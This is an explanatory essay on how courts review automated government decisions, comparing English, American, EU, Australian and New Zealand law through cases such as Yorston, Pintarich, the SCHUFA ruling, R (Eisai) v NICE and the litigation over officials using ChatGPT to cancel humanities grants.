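# Judicial review of automated government decisions and its limits

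## What judicial review is and how governments automate decisions

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a public decision was lawful, procedurally fair and rational. It applies to ministries, local councils, police forces, school districts and regulators, and is one of the main ways a private person can hold the state to the law. An automated decision is a public decision that software makes, or that relies heavily on software output, whether or not an official signs it. Such decisions now affect people's benefits, visas, jobs and liberty.

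Nobody has a full count of the automated systems governments use. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that a British legal charity's register of algorithmic tools in UK administrative decision-making held 55 as of 2025. The real number is presumably higher, since the register can include only the tools its keepers have found out about.

Public law developed to hold human officials to account and has not adapted to automated decisions. The Law Commission proposes legal reforms for England and Wales. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) describes judicial review as "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, and the commission plans a project on a new framework. New Zealand also has no overarching law on the subject, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*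 (2026), and the country's justice minister has asked for a review.

### Review, appeal and the three questions

Suppose a woman loses a disability benefit because a program scored her as fit for work. If she can appeal on the merits, a tribunal may reconsider the medical evidence, conclude that she cannot work and award the benefit. On judicial review, a court examines how the agency reached its decision. If the agency acted unlawfully, the court will usually cancel the decision and send it back, and the agency may refuse her again if it does so lawfully. According to *Judicial review*, an official public guide from the Judiciary of England and Wales, the court will not substitute its own view of the correct decision, and anyone who thinks a decision was simply incorrect may do better to appeal. But such appeals exist only where a statute creates them, so for some people judicial review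 is the only route to a court.

A reviewing court mainly asks whether the public body had the legal power to do what it did, whether the procedure was fair, and whether the result was rational.

A public body can misuse a power it holds by pursuing the wrong purpose, ignoring something relevant or handing the decision to somebody the statute did not choose. It can also apply a policy so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case, which English lawyers call fettering of discretion. *AI and Public Law*, by the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025), describes fairness in English law as requiring an unbiased decision-maker who hears from the right people and, in some circumstances, gives reasons. Review for rationality comes closest to judging the merits because the court looks at the outcome, but it intervenes only if that outcome lay outside the range open to a reasonable decision-maker.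 The Institute for Government, a London think tank, calls this "a very high bar".

### Why courts in different places ask them differently

English judges developed their version of judicial review case by case around individual officials, so it is awkward to apply to software. Lord Sales (2025) recounts in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that English law historically had no concept of the state as a legal actor. Judges issued writs to keep lower courts, and later administrators, within their powers, and they expected the official to explain the decision. The usual test of the result is irrationality, also called Wednesbury unreasonableness after a case from the 1940s. Where a decision interferes with a human right, the court may apply the more demanding test of proportionality and ask whether the interference was suitable, necessary and balanced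 against its aim.

American federal courts start from section 706 of title 5 of the US Code, which requires them to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, violates a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's statutory authority or omits a required procedure (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Scope of review*, 2011). To decide whether an action is arbitrary or capricious, a court asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained its action satisfactorily. The statute binds only federal agencies, so people in dispute with a state or a school district often turn to the Constitution instead. They may invoke procedural due process, which guarantees notice and a meaningful hearing before the state takes life, liberty or property, or rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, under which a measure survives if it could rationally serve a legitimate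 aim.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that since 1887, technological change has pushed American agencies to become more sophisticated, which has made them harder for courts and Congress to follow. In response, review of agencies' procedures replaced oversight of the substance of their decisions. Caputo thinks this has slowed agencies down without securing democratic control of them. If so, adding another layer of procedure for AI may not help much.

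The EU treaty text on EUR-Lex, the Union's official law site, lists four grounds for reviewing the EU's own acts: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application, and misuse of powers. These grounds derive from French administrative law, and the third is broad enough to include general principles such as proportionality. EU legislation also deals with automation directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that control access to public benefits as high-risk. A European judge can therefore often ask whether a specific rule allowed the system, while an American judge has to extend a general rule to cover it.

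Britain is now between the two. It kept article 22 after leaving the EU, but in 2025 Parliament limited the ban to decisions using especially sensitive data, such as medical records. Sales explains that a body may fully automate decisions using other data if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### Four kinds of system

How much a court can inspect depends on how the software works. The simplest systems follow rules written by a programmer. Sales gives the example of a program that uses "if A, then B" logic to check eligibility for a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills. A judge, perhaps with some help, can read the rule, compare it with the statute and work through the claimant's case by hand.

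Governments often use coded rules to make decisions without human involvement. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, a comparative study from 2026, Conticelli discusses a hypothetical case, inspired by Dutch experience, in which a restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus on a government website. The site tells her that she does not qualify, but gives no reasons and no way to correct the form. Even a readable rule can be a bad one. Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, counted wages by the date they arrived, so a worker whose payday fell on a weekend could receive two salaries in one monthly period and lose benefit. The Court of Appeal held this irrational in *Johnson* (2020), and the judges could see exactly what the rule did because the regulations spelled it out.

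A statistical score adds up weighted factors. People choose the factors and calculate the weights from past data, and anyone who has the formula can work out how much each factor contributed. Suppose a fraud score gives 2 points for every late report and 5 for a change of address. Someone with two late reports and one move scores 9, with more than half of that coming from the move. A court can redo the sum and then ask whether moving house has any proper connection with the purpose of the statute, which the weights don't show. Scores are mostly advisory; an official or a judge sees the number and then decides, as the sentencing judge did in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.

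With a learned model, the program finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. Sales writes that learning algorithms differ from older statistical methods because they do not produce results that assign explanatory power to particular variables. A neural network may have millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and seeing them all would not help a judge understand why one applicant failed.

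There is still much to inspect besides the model itself, such as the training data, the agency's tests, the error rates for different groups and how the output shifts when one input changes. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal ruled against the police partly because they had not satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. The judges could reach that conclusion without examining the model's internal workings. Systems of this kind also usually advise, flagging a face or a benefit claim for a person to look into. Being flagged can itself have consequences, however, if it means an investigation or a delayed payment.

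Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are learned models too, but they also write prose that reads like reasons. Civil servants with no technical training can use them through a chat window. A court could examine the instructions and documents the official supplied, the model's output and any changes the official made before signing. The output may explain a refusal fluently without describing what actually produced it, and a second run of the same model may give a different text. Formally these systems tend to advise, since an official adopts the draft, but an official who adopts every draft unread has in substance let the model decide.

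Real procedures mix these types. A learned model may pick out a claim, a coded rule may suspend the payment and a language model may write the letter. Calling a program's output "advice" also doesn't establish how much it affects the decision. Conticelli compares the restaurant owner's case with that of a woman who wants a licence for a newspaper kiosk. In her case an AI program gives the local authority only an opinion, but Conticelli notes that the opinion may still influence the final decision.

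### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when an affected person or a judge cannot see why it gave its output. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Lord Sales (2024) lists three sources of opacity, drawn from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy and intrinsic complexity. The distinction matters in court because a measure that addresses one source may not help with another.

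Deliberate secrecy occurs when someone who understands the system refuses to explain it, usually to protect intellectual property. In Houston, for example, a private company withheld the formula behind teachers' performance scores. A court can order disclosure and, if the material is commercially sensitive, limit access to a small group of lawyers and experts who must keep it confidential.

Technical illiteracy is the reader's inability to understand code. A pensioner whom the electricity program turned down could receive its complete source code and still not understand the decision, although a programmer might find the fault in an afternoon. Expert witnesses can explain the code, but Sales warns that they will be expensive and slow, and that cross-examining them is alien to English judicial review, which normally relies on written evidence.

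Neither remedy removes intrinsic complexity. Engineers can produce every parameter of a face-matching network and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could check, why it matched two faces. Sales suggests that where a public authority cannot explain its system through evidence, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to take it again. This is a proposal in a conference paper, not a court ruling, but it would make the body that chose the system bear the consequences of its complexity.

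Coded rules can be hard to scrutinize because they are secret or because the reader doesn't understand code, but experts can follow them unless there are a great many. Learned models and language models can present all three problems (secrecy, unreadable code and complexity), so a claimant who spends months overcoming a company's secrecy may then find that the company does not fully understand the system either.

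### The case that judges make for automation

Judges who write about these dangers are generally not hostile to automation. Sales notes that a program decides faster and with less labour, which helps both the person waiting and the budget. He adds that automation can make decisions more consistent. In immigration or welfare, a machine can check each decision against all the earlier ones, which no caseworker could do, and people sometimes decide on a whim without knowing it. A well-built system can also leave an audit trail, much fuller than the record many human decisions leave, that shows citizens and reviewers how the state used its power in a particular case.

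He also claims greater accuracy, citing research in which doctors who used AI assessed heart scans more accurately. This seems weak evidence for a claim about government offices, where often no later test shows who was right.

Italian administrative courts have made similar points. Conticelli reports that they regard algorithms as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration because algorithms make public bodies more efficient. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), who heads civil justice in England and Wales, applies the argument to the courts. He expects machines to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges, and far more quickly and cheaply. He accepts that the government may use AI to set the amount of a pension. But a final judicial decision is the pensioner's last chance to challenge that amount, so he thinks people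 should give up a human judge only with informed consent and after legislation.

The strength of the case depends on the type of system. An audit trail is a gain when the system follows coded rules. A learned model's log may record every step without explaining any of them, and Sales accepts that the argument from audit trails fails for many opaque systems. Consistency also means that a single mistake affects everybody. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on the false assumption that welfare recipients earned their income evenly over time, and the government later refunded hundreds of thousands of people.

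### The order of questions

Justice Michelle Gordon (2026), in *Opening Remarks*, to an Australian conference, gave a checklist for public uses of AI: lawful authority, procedural fairness, transparency and explainability, intelligible reasons, and reviewability. Sales likewise thinks that officials must first ask whether they have the legal power to decide in this way at all. There is a practical advantage in starting there, since a court that finds no power need not understand the software. A case can end at any stage, and judges do not always keep to one sequence, but the questions follow one another roughly like this:

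1. Is there a decision that a court can review, and did the law allow the body to automate it?
2. What documents, data and reasons did the decision-maker actually consider (lawyers call these the record), and can the claimant and the court obtain them?
3. Did the person have notice of the case against them and a real chance to contest the score or output?
4. Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the result?
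5. If an official or a judge had the last word, did that person exercise judgment or just accept what the machine produced?
6. Was the result reasonable or, where a right is at stake, proportionate?
7. How much weight should the court give to the agency's own expertise on any of this?
8. If the decision was unlawful, what should the court order, for this claimant and for everyone else whom the same system got wrong?

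## Establishing that there is a decision to review and a power to automate it

Before a court examines government software, the claimant must identify a decision or some other use of public power, have enough of a stake in it (standing), sue before the deadline, and still have a live dispute when the judge hears the case. If events have already settled the dispute, the claim is moot and the court will usually dismiss it. A claimant who meets these requirements can then argue that the law never allowed the agency to automate the task.

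### A wrong date in a criminal record

In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked New Zealand's Ministry of Justice for his convictions history report. Ministry software compiles these reports from the courts' case management system. His report gave the same date for each conviction and its sentence, although he had been convicted before he was sentenced. On one set of charges, the court convicted him on 19 March 2007 and sentenced him on 15 August. The system held the right conviction date until he was sentenced, after which the software put the sentencing date in both columns.

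Yorston sued without a lawyer and alleged that somebody had maliciously falsified his record. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2025), Justice Radich of the High Court of New Zealand found that the software was to blame and that the court could not review its output. He held that the ministry had obtained the court data lawfully, and that filling in a report by computer was neither a statutory decision nor an exercise of public power. He called it "essentially mechanical", a phrase from earlier cases, one of them about an agency accepting and registering an application. He added that the result might be different if the ministry had delegated to software something that would otherwise count as a decision.

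Three judges of New Zealand's Court of Appeal disagreed with him on this point in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). The ministry had adopted the computer systems and ran them, and police and judges used the data every day, particularly in sentencing. Producing a report was therefore an exercise of the government's executive powers and "must be amenable to review". The judges followed a 2018 ruling about a salmon company, in which the High Court had said that the question with a mechanistic decision is how far review should go, not whether it is available. They did not say how far review should go.

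Yorston still lost, because he had already obtained the corrections he sued for and the appeal was moot. By the time of the High Court hearing, the ministry had sent him a new report without the conviction-date column, and an official had corrected a wrong offence date in a second report. He also complained about a record listing 19 convictions, nine of which a court had quashed. He said officials had produced it at a family conference about custody of his children and police had relied on it when his partner applied for a firearms licence. The judges could not take this complaint further because they had no copy of what the conference or the police had seen.

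Because the appeal failed for that reason, the judges did not need to decide whether the report was reviewable, and a later court could treat their view as persuasive but not binding. The law firm Simpson Grierson nevertheless tells agencies, in *Automation under review*, to assume that a court may review automated outputs that materially affect people's rights or interests.

On 3 July, the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused leave for a further appeal in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). It held that no live issue remained and that Yorston had achieved everything he could through judicial review. The judges shared the lower court's concern that one system had produced several errors in two reports, one of which sentencing courts rely on daily. But they found that the proposed appeal raised no matter of general or public importance, and they left the ruling on reviewability in place.

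### Whether a decision needs a human mind

An Australian court has suggested that there may be no decision unless a person has made up their mind. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with him and then entered details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter agreeing to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, inclusive of interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Because of this letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and eventually waived only part of the interest.

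In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges thought that Pintarich had read the letter correctly but ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano, the tax officer, had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such situations to be rare.

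Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without checking the typing, the tax office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no difference when a template supplied the words. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare. Departments already used automated systems to make bulk decisions, and people became involved only if somebody asked for a review, so he thought the legal idea of a decision had to change.

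The majority's test could cause trouble if courts applied it to full automation. When a program decides a claim by itself, nobody goes through a mental process. The agency could then argue that there is no decision to review if the program refused the claim, or that it never agreed to pay if the program granted it. But *Pintarich* was about a faulty letter, and the majority said that its test might not suit every issue. The taxpayer also wanted to hold the tax office to the letter, whereas most claimants want the computer's output set aside.

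Kerr's approach seems better suited to automated decisions, because the recipient of a letter can judge from it what appears to have been decided but cannot know what an official was thinking. But an agency may then have to stand by a software error that favours someone. Kerr answered that the law has separate ways to correct or recall a mistaken decision, and that an agency can sometimes treat its own decision as void if it made a serious enough legal mistake.

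### When a score is the decision

A score creates a different difficulty because whoever calculates it can say that someone else makes the decision. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA, and then challenged that decision in an administrative court.

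The German court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions, so OQ's case depended on whether the score counted as one. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

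The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty under these rules to give OQ the information she wanted would have fallen on the bank, which generally would not have had it, rather than on SCHUFA, which did. On the court's reading, article 22 prohibits the scoring itself unless the person explicitly consents, the scoring is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

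Article 22 also binds public bodies, so the ruling matters for government risk scores. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. If a welfare office suspends payment in 95 of every 100 cases that its software rates as high risk, the rating looks like the real decision. It looks much more like advice if officials suspend payment in only 40. The court set no threshold, and the claimant needs figures that usually only the agency holds.

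### Standing and deadlines

Standing is rarely a problem for someone whose own benefit or visa an agency has refused, but people whom a decision affects indirectly may lack it. Yorston, for example, asked the High Court to halt his partner's appeal over a firearms licence because police had put his record in evidence. The judge replied that any such application was for his partner to make.

People whom a system has flagged without visible consequences may lack standing to sue. American federal courts require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court applied that rule in a case against a private credit agency whose name-matching software had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Those whose reports the company had never sent to a business could not sue for damages. A person with a high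 government fraud score might fail for the same reason if nobody has acted on the score. English courts require only a "sufficient interest", which campaign groups can often show.

Deadlines are a particular problem when an agency does not reveal that it used software. In England a claimant must generally apply promptly, and at the latest three months after the grounds for the claim arose. Suppose a woman receives a refusal in January and learns from a newspaper in June that a program had scored her application. The deadline has passed, and she has to persuade a judge to extend it. Even a claimant who knows about the system from the start may struggle because, as Sales observes, lawyers must collect obscure technical details and brief experts within the same short period.

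### Software is neither a minister nor an officer

If there is a decision to review, the next issue is who had the power to make it. Statutes usually give a power to a minister, a particular officer or a public body, and a computer program is none of these. English law generally does not let the person Parliament chose pass the decision to someone else, because the chosen person could then avoid responsibility for it. The same objection can apply when the decision passes to other people. An American court found that outsiders had taken the decisions to cancel a set of humanities grants.

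The Carltona doctrine has long allowed officials to take decisions that a statute assigns to a minister. In 1943 the owners of a factory complained that an official had decided to requisition it, although the statute gave that power to the Commissioners of Works. The Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because ministers have too much to do to take every decision personally. In law, a suitable official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

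Part of this reasoning applies to software. A department with millions of claims to process can argue that it needs computers just as a wartime minister needed officials. But the doctrine also depends on the minister having picked somebody of suitable rank who can think about the case and explain the outcome. Sales warns public bodies not to assume that the doctrine covers an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a program. He sees little difficulty where an official actively decides with a computer's help. The doubt arises where the system decides alone, or where an official supervises it without taking part in individual cases.

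An agency might reply that the program is only a tool and that a human took the decision in advance by approving the rule. This argument is fairly convincing for a coded rule, such as a fixed income limit, under a statute that leaves no discretion. The official who approved the rule knew what would happen to an applicant one pound over the limit. The argument is much less convincing for a model trained on data, because the official who approved it did not know which applicants it would turn down. Where the statute does give discretion, Sales thinks that a system may be unlawful if the person who holds that discretion does not oversee it.

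### Statutes that authorise the computer

Legislation can remove the doubt. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission new laws, advises that a system needs express statutory authority before it can make a decision under legislation. The usual clause names a minister or senior official and deems the system's decisions to be that person's. In his *Pintarich* dissent, Justice Kerr mentioned an early example, a 2011 law on registering business names.

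A deeming clause deals with two objections, because the law then recognises a decision and attributes it to someone with the power to make it. This is still a fiction, since the official named on the decision may never have heard of the applicant, and the clause does not explain why the system refused them. Some decisions are also less suitable for automation than others. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel distinguishes decisions on objective criteria from those that need judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person. Departments should take legal advice before automating decisions that need judgement, and Senate committees check whether a bill would let a machine apply fixed criteria where each case deserves consideration on its merits.

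Australia has passed many such clauses but no general law. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision making by government*, counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with nothing beyond the bare authority. The latest fight has been over the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which supports people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Human Technology Institute (2026), based at a Sydney university, told a Senate inquiry that the government's bill would let the scheme's chief executive automate many types of decision. The House of Representatives amended the bill in July, the Australian Department of Health, in *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), set out more changes in August, and Parliament passed it that month, as Weisenberger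 (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?*

Australia may get a general law on automated decisions, as the royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews) reports that the government has made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework for federal agencies. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill that would require agencies to disclose their use of automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and offer a quick review. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) cites aged care, where she says an algorithm determined older people's funding for most of a year and no official could override it. A narrower protection starts sooner. From 10 December 2026 organisations must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Herbert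 Smith Freehills Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025). That may help people find out that there is something to challenge, but it doesn't give any agency the power to automate.

Britain has no general statute on automating government decisions either, though some individual Acts deal with it. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. Most Acts do not mention automation. Sales remarks that legislators have often not considered it, even in modern statutes, which leaves judges to decide whether words written for human officials can cover software. The data protection changes of 2025 do not settle this, because they restrict what a body may do with personal data, and a body that complies with them still needs a power to make the decision.

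### Correcting one file or withdrawing the tool

An agency that expects to lose can often end the case by giving the claimant what they asked for. The British Home Office used a "streaming" tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green for risk, partly on the basis of the applicant's nationality. Sales says the ratings significantly affected the outcome of applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, sought judicial review, arguing that the tool was discriminatory. In August 2020, before any hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, without accepting that it had acted unlawfully.

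In one sense they had, since future applicants would no longer face that tool. But no judge ruled on whether the Home Office may sort people by nationality in this way, so the next claimant and the designers of the replacement had no judgment to go by. Withdrawing the tool did not cancel any refusal it had contributed to. Someone the Home Office had refused a year earlier had probably missed the deadline, and would have had to start a new claim without knowing what rating the tool had given them.

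In Yorston's case the ministry did even less for other people. It told him that a named employee would produce a tailor-made report whenever he needed one. The software fault had still not been fixed when the High Court gave judgment, and it would presumably affect anyone sentenced some time after conviction. When the appeal judges asked why one system contained several errors, the government's lawyer could not explain, because the case had not been about that. Although Yorston's claim had exposed the fault, the High Court said that the ministry would be entitled to its legal costs. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand made no costs order for the appeal because he had raised significant issues.

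A court can still hear a case after the disputed decision has been corrected. SCHUFA told the EU judges that it had already erased OQ's score, but they still answered the German court's question because they refuse such questions only when they are plainly hypothetical or irrelevant. In the United States, a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the FBI had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not meet the test and allowed his case to continue.

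English judges may also hear a moot claim if there is a good reason in the public interest. The standard example is a point of statutory interpretation that affects many similar cases and does not require a detailed look at the facts. A claim about whether a statute allows a minister to use software at all could qualify, but a claim that a particular tool discriminates probably would not, because the court would need detailed evidence of how the tool worked.

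## Obtaining the record of how the system decided

A court can review an automated decision only on the evidence in front of it, and nearly all of that evidence starts out with the agency or its software supplier. When a program stops a woman's benefit, she has the refusal letter and perhaps a few screenshots, while the agency has the code, the data, the test results and officials' emails about whether the system worked. Her case may depend on whether she can make the agency hand over enough of this material, and on whether anybody kept it.

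### What the agency must hand over

In the United States, a court reviewing a federal agency's action under section 706 looks at the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers considered directly or indirectly. That should include a score or a chatbot's answer if an official relied on it. But the agency compiles the record itself, and judges normally presume it is complete. If the plaintiff can show that something is missing, or that officials acted in bad faith, the judge may order the agency to add to the record. The judge may also allow discovery, the stage of litigation in which each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath.

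English judicial review ordinarily has no discovery stage. Sales explains that the courts rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to give the court a full explanation of every fact relevant to the issues. Judges usually refuse to order disclosure that would contradict the body's evidence unless they already have some reason to think the evidence inaccurate. Relying on candour is much cheaper than discovery, and it works well if the official who made the decision can explain it.

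Officials often can't explain how software produced a result. A caseworker may honestly describe the risk score she saw on her screen without knowing how the program calculated it. The public body's lawyers are supposed to make reasonable enquiries, so they should ask whoever built or ran the system, and a judge may draw inferences against a body that held something back. But the claimant has to notice that something is missing, and she may need evidence that the official account is wrong before she can obtain the documents that would prove it.

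In the EU and Britain, a person can also use data-protection law to ask for information without suing. The agency must supply the personal data it holds about her and, if it took a significant decision solely by automated means, "meaningful information about the logic involved". It has one month to answer and may take two more if the request is complex. In England, a reply that takes the full three months could arrive just as the time limit for judicial review expires. The right covers only her own data, which will not show whether the system treats one group worse than another. Companies and universities have no such right.

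An expert may then have to explain the material to the judge. Sales says English courts hear expert evidence in judicial review only when they need it to understand the technical context, and he thinks they will have to become more willing to admit it. How much an expert adds depends on the system. In the leading American case about a language model, the crucial evidence was a question in plain English and a spreadsheet of answers.

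### How officials used ChatGPT to cancel grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The cancellation letters cited the president's agenda and did not mention AI. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued in New York that May. A year later, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon set out what had happened.

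Because the president had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and some other subjects, NEH staff had begun by rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection with those subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Neither man had worked in government or administered grants before joining the Trump administration.

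Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He did not define "DEI" and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

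"Relate at all" is a very broad test, and some of the answers were bizarre. One project, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the hashtag "#DEI". Another project would have used special imaging to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses. ChatGPT also classified this as DEI, saying it would shed light on Jewish thought.

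The exact wording of the prompt is uncertain. According to the exhibit list that ACLS, the first-named plaintiff, put online, Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions and also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". McMahon does not quote that instruction, and the answer about plastics contains one of the banned phrases. Either ChatGPT did not follow the instruction or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. This uncertainty made no difference to this case, but in a closer case a small change in wording might alter many answers, so a claimant would need every version.

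Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final list, which he sent to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT and later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent the notices from an email address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived.

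### From 27 documents to about 3,700

The court had hardly any of this in July 2025, when McMahon temporarily suspended the cancellations. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win on freedom of speech, but they had not yet shown the same for their claim that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants.

For a decision that affected about 1,400 grants, the government produced a record of only 27 documents, all from the NEH. None of them explained who chose the grants or how, and none mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. The plaintiffs could show that material was missing partly because McDonald had said in sworn statements that DOGE staff were closely involved, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a summary of the court file.

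On 18 December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record with material from DOGE and the other agencies involved, including a spreadsheet that officials had edited together. She reasoned that she could not tell whether the agency had examined the relevant data without seeing what it had looked at, and that she could not accept reasons written afterwards as a substitute.

The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld another 96 as privileged. McMahon ordered it to release those too. Many were messages between officials who were not lawyers, and she held that DOGE's lawyers had no authority to represent other agencies. When the arguments continued after her deadline, she replied, "Produce the documents now," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, which covers the companion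 suit. The plaintiffs also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. Only the new documents and this testimony revealed how DOGE had used ChatGPT.

McDonald's ignorance shows the weakness of relying on an official's explanation. In an English case, he would have been the obvious person to make a statement on the agency's behalf, and he could honestly have left out ChatGPT. A careful government lawyer would also have asked Fox. If nobody had done so, the claimants would have had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

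### What the judge decided and what she left open

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had chosen grants based on the viewpoints it associated with them and their connection with the previous administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to decide which grants to cancel. And they were ultra vires, or beyond the officials' powers, because no statute allowed DOGE to select or cancel NEH grants. The government had tried to blame ChatGPT for the classifications, but McMahon replied that AI-generated labels become the government's own for constitutional purposes once officials adopt them.

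McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that contains section 706. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that some disputes about cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The Authors Guild accepted that those orders appeared to rule out its APA claims in McMahon's court, but preserved the point for appeal. She could grant the same relief on the other grounds, so she left the question for the Supreme Court. The judgment is therefore not a precedent for holding that cancelling a grant because of an undefined question to a chatbot is arbitrary and capricious, although her description of the process strongly suggests that she disapproved of it.

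This makes the record harder for later plaintiffs to obtain. The APA requires the agency to produce the whole record, and McMahon relied on that requirement when she ordered the government to produce more. If courts send APA claims about grants elsewhere, a grant holder in an ordinary federal court may have to seek the documents through discovery on a constitutional claim, and the government will probably resist.

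The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering whether the cancellations breached equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a Washington legal group.

The case was unusual. The plaintiffs included national associations with thousands of members, more than 1,400 grants were at stake, and the judge was prepared to enforce her orders against an uncooperative government. Someone contesting a single benefit payment is unlikely to get 3,700 documents or a day to question the official who wrote the prompt.

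### Getting a model that runs

The humanities plaintiffs mostly needed to read what officials had done, but reading is often not enough when a decision rests on a numerical model. *R (Eisai) v NICE* (2008) concerned Eisai's drug for Alzheimer's disease, which the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence had approved only for some patients. The institute advised the health service on which treatments were worth paying for, and it based its advice about this drug on a computer model of the drug's costs and benefits. During the consultation, it gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model, which the company could not run with different assumptions.

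The Court of Appeal held that withholding a working copy of the model was unfair. If the model assumed that the drug delayed a patient's move into a care home by two months, Eisai could argue that the right figure was four, but without a working copy it could not readily show whether the change would make the drug good value. *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the Legal Action Group's digest of the ruling, gives the principle that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh what fairness requires. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reported that the House of Lords refused to hear an appeal and that NICE accepted it must release working versions of its models on request.

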